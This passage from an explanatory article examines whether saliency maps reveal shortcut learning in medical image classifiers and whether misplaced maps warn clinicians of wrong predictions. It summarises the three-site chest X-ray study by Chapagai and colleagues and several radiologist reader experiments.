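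$$\rho=\frac{r_{ts}-r_{tb}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}} .$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76, so most of the resemblance to the sex network remains.

To validate OSCAR, Achara and colleagues controlled how strongly sex was linked to fluid around the lung in 10,000 training X-rays. When only 50 X-rays went against the link, the partial correlation was about 0.9 with one network architecture and 0.8 with another. As they raised that number to 4,000, the correlation fell towards zero, and the classifier became more accurate on the group of patients it had done worst on. The measure therefore followed the classifier's reliance on sex. On photographs of faces, it also stayed stable when they retrained the networks with different random seeds.

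The amount of information about sex inside the network was a much poorer guide. A simple model predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.924 from the suspect network's internal features and an AUROC of 0.909 from the balanced network's.

Achara and colleagues also tested whether OSCAR had found the right regions. They reduced the influence of regions it linked to the shortcut and increased the influence of those it linked to the task, then measured accuracy in the group for which the classifier was least accurate. As a control, they shuffled the region scores.

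| Images and network | No change | OSCAR's regions | Shuffled regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 21% | 75% | 21% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17% | 38% | 27% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 26% | 30% | 21% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 35% | 33% | 26% |

On faces, where cues to sex can be concentrated in areas such as the jaw, the adjustment helped a lot. On chest X-rays it made little difference, as one would expect if the cue were spread across the image. OSCAR's region scores for the X-rays were widely spread too, and Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the reason. But they say the gain may also have been small because the fluid isn't in the same place in every patient, so no fixed set of regions suits them all. The cue also seemed more concentrated in the InceptionV3 scores than in the ResNet50 scores, although both networks had learned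 from the same X-rays.

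## Can a misplaced map warn a clinician of a wrong prediction?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that a misplaced saliency map is a poor warning of a wrong prediction. In the largest test, on chest X-rays from three sites, the classifier's own confidence predicted its errors better than the maps did, and the maps added almost nothing to it. In one experiment, heat maps made radiologists more accurate, but the radiologists who saw them overruled a smaller share of the AI's wrong predictions.

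### What a warning would need

A good warning would help clinicians, because wrong advice from AI misleads even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

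A saliency map could act as a safeguard if its placement showed whether the prediction was reliable. Some clinics that use AI on chest X-rays already treat the maps as a quality check, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a radiologist says the heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

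A misplaced map is informative only if it is more common with wrong predictions than with right ones. Let $q$ be the share of predictions that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong predictions with a misplaced map, and $f$ the share of right predictions with one. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{misplaced map})=\frac{qs}{qs+(1-q)f}.$$

Suppose 20% of predictions are wrong, and the map is misplaced for 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones. A prediction with a misplaced map then has a 60% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all predictions. If the map is also misplaced for 60% of the correct predictions, that chance is 20%, the same as for all predictions.

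The benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues showed that maps on mammograms are often misplaced even when the prediction is right. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* (2026) reports that maps missed the relevant areas when a classifier misjudged bone tumours, but its evidence is a few example images.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested the idea on 25,554 chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ChestX-ray14, then tested both on new X-rays from the same hospital, CheXpert X-rays from Stanford, and VinDr-CXR X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of an X-ray and a finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. The main analysis covered flags, the decisions in which a network reported a finding. Depending on the network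 and the site, 47% to 66% of flags were wrong.

They made Grad-CAM maps for all the flags, and LIME and SHAP maps for the flags on up to 500 X-rays per site. Software outlined the chest on each X-ray, and they scored every map by its enrichment:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's saliency inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the saliency, the enrichment is 1.5. A uniform map scores 1.

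Chapagai and colleagues set out three hypotheses before the analysis. They expected maps of the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and maps of wrong flags to be less concentrated than maps of right ones. They also expected that adding enrichment to the network's confidence would help detect errors at new hospitals. Their main measure of confidence was the margin, the distance between the network's output and its threshold for reporting a finding. They combined the margin with a measure of how similar the network's outputs were for an X-ray and its mirror image.

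The results for the first hypothesis were mixed. The convolutional network's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and none became more concentrated. The transformer's maps became more concentrated in some cases and less in others, so a clinician can't tell from a change in concentration alone whether the predictions have become less reliable.

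The table gives the AUROC of each score for ranking right flags above wrong ones.

| Site | Convolutional: enrichment alone | Convolutional: margin alone | Convolutional: change from adding enrichment to confidence | Transformer: enrichment alone | Transformer: change from adding enrichment to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
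| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Adding enrichment never helped much. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

In Hanoi, adding map concentration to confidence made error detection worse for the convolutional network. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted the combined score at the training hospital, where flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence. In Hanoi they were more often right, so the score wrongly treated concentration as a sign of error. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the two sites, so it wasn't peculiar to Grad-CAM.

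Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of findings, because enrichment was close to useless within single findings at both sites. In an invented example, enlarged hearts always have more concentrated maps than lung lesions, whether the flag is right or wrong:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags for an enlarged heart | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Right flags for a lung lesion | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
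| AUROC of enrichment | 0.34 | 0.65 |

A concentrated map suggests that a flag for an enlarged heart is wrong at hospital A and right at hospital B, although the map contains no information about whether any particular flag is right. A hospital can't know in advance which pattern it will have.

Refitting the combined score with labelled X-rays from each site didn't improve the detection of wrong flags either, but it raised the AUROC for detecting missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new site. Chapagai and colleagues added this analysis after the planned ones and treat it as exploratory.

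Confidence was a better guide to wrong flags than map concentration, though still a modest one. Keeping only the half of the convolutional network's flags with the largest margin cut the share of wrong flags in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting flags by map concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all.

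### Why a false alarm can have a convincing map

A confident false positive needs strong evidence somewhere in the image, usually in the chest. With CAM, the map's values average to the class score minus its bias, so a high score requires high values somewhere in the map. If a network mistakes an old lung scar for a tumour, a faithful map will mark the scar, and a reader who checks only that the map falls on something suspicious in the lung will accept the prediction. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect flags.

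A correct prediction can also have a misplaced map. If a classifier detects a pneumothorax from the chest drain, a faithful map marks the drain, but the patient does have a pneumothorax. The map shows a problem with the classifier's method, and a clinician who overruled the prediction because of the map would make a mistake.

Maps can also mislead when the classifier reports no disease. For the convolutional network, missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives. Chapagai and colleagues interpret the misses as cases where the evidence was strong but fell just short of the threshold. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026), an AI system gave one breast cancer a score of only 0.087, although its map overlapped the lesion.

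Enrichment is a coarse measure of whether a map looks right. A map that highlights the wrong lung or a tube inside the chest still counts as plausible. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map, so there were few grossly misplaced maps to detect. A radiologist would look more closely and might notice that the marked tissue is healthy.

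A finer measure is hard to design because a false positive has no disease to outline. Its map would fail any test of overlap, and in practice the clinician has no outline to compare it with. There is some sign that position matters for the convolutional network, whose hit rate at Stanford was 0.687 on findings it had flagged and 0.541 on all outlined findings. The transformer's hit rate was lower on findings it had flagged (0.151) than on all outlined findings (0.368). Some of the errors at the training hospital may also be errors in its labels, which came from reports, but panels of radiologists labelled the X-rays from the other two sites.

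### Reassurance about one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods can't provide the assurance people want from them for individual patients. One reason they give is that even a perfect account of how a classifier reached its output would not show that the output is true. A heat map provides even less, since it marks a place without showing what the network responded to there.

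Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed, and they caution against making explanations a requirement for clinical use. Such testing would catch a failure in Chapagai and colleagues' results, where the convolutional network detected 42.4% of pulmonary oedema cases at the training hospital but 0.8% at Stanford. The network still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well (AUROC 0.83), but its threshold was wrong for the new hospital. It reported so few cases of oedema there that a clinician who checked the map beside each one would have had almost none to check.

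But testing only measures how often a classifier is wrong, not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The margin varies from patient to patient, but with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69, a doctor can't rely on it for firm reassurance about one patient either.

### Finding faults across many images

Maps may still be useful to developers, who can investigate a suspicious pattern before anyone relies on the classifier. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* shows two brain scans that a network classified correctly. A method called ReX marked roughly the area of the tumour in one scan and the eyeball in the other. The misplaced map would have been a false alarm about that patient, since the prediction was correct, but it exposed a fault in the classifier. According to CHAI, this fault is common and led developers to remove eyes and skulls from scans before training.

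Developers can also look across many maps for patterns that a single map is too unreliable to show. Suppose maps peak on a hospital's marker in 15% of X-rays if the classifier relies on the marker and in 5% if it doesn't. One map that peaks there is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the marker. Among 1,000 X-rays, though, a developer would expect about 150 such maps if it does and 50 if it doesn't, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

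A map can show that a classifier relies on a marker only if the developer knows what maps look like for a classifier that ignores it. In the watermark experiments on cats and dogs, maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to rely on it, and averaging more maps would not have removed that error. Maps therefore need a follow-up test. In the COVID-19 study, maps highlighted the hospital markers, and swapping the markers between X-rays confirmed that the markers affected the prediction.

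Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend clinicians' use of explanations. They point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. They also suggest combining explanations with information about a system's training data and reliability, and asking clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Their main medical evidence is an experiment with radiologists, which they cite as showing that heat maps help experts overrule wrong predictions, but the radiologists' results don't support that claim.

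### Radiologists overruled fewer errors

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All of them saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
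| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The radiologists found no more lesions with the maps than without them, so the whole gain came from X-rays that showed no lesion. The figures imply that accuracy on those X-rays rose from about 68% to 77%. With the maps, the radiologists followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Heat maps can therefore improve radiologists' accuracy without helping them notice wrong predictions.

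The difference in overruling is uncertain, because the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. Still, the difference does not support the idea that maps help people notice errors. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but that was true only in their other experiment, in which factory workers inspected circuit boards. The workers overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heat maps and 86.4% without. Those heat maps marked where a product differed from a faultless one, which is closer to locating the defect than to explaining a classifier.

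### Biased models shown with their maps

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether image-based explanations help clinicians when an AI model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians used chest X-rays and other clinical information to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations with the predictions.

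| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Explanations reduced the loss of accuracy from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A real benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate with the biased model than without AI.

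Faulty maps can't be the whole reason for this result, because most of the harm remained even when the maps revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in a model biased towards patients over 80. The clinicians were not radiologists, who might recognise a misplaced map more quickly.

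### Newer reader studies

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, deliberately used a weak AI system, which was right on only 12 of 21 sets of X-rays of the arm and hand. In 2021, they asked each of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in three sets. Participants answered first without help, again after seeing the heat map, and a final time after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

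| Accuracy | No AI | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy fell slightly after they saw the heat map, though the change wasn't statistically significant. On X-rays with an abnormality, the fall was significant, from 65.9% to 57.6% when the two groups count equally. But participants saw each heat map before they knew what the AI had predicted, so the experiment is a better test of whether the maps help people find an abnormality than of whether they help people reject a wrong diagnosis. Many participants used mobile phones, which may help explain the low accuracy.

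The more accurate the AI is, the less a saliency map can add. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

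*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. But the radiologists always read the images without the maps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same images twice.

The best sign that a map might warn of a wrong prediction comes from a study of face photographs. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants identified genetic syndromes with the help of AI predictions, and some also saw which areas the classifier had used. When the prediction was wrong, average confidence fell by 0.154 among participants who saw these areas and by 0.056 among those who didn't. When the prediction was right, confidence rose by 0.409 and 0.296, respectively. We would expect this pattern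 if the maps helped participants recognize wrong predictions, but the standard errors were large, and wrong predictions still misled some participants in both groups.

Clinicians' opinions of the maps are separate from the maps' effect on decisions. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnoses. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested.

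In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026), 47 neurosurgeons rated five possible additions to an AI system that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. Maps of the system's certainty had the highest average rating, 4.18 out of 5, and saliency maps had the lowest, 3.62. The displays were mock-ups, so the ratings reflect what surgeons thought of each idea, not how well it would have helped them catch an error.
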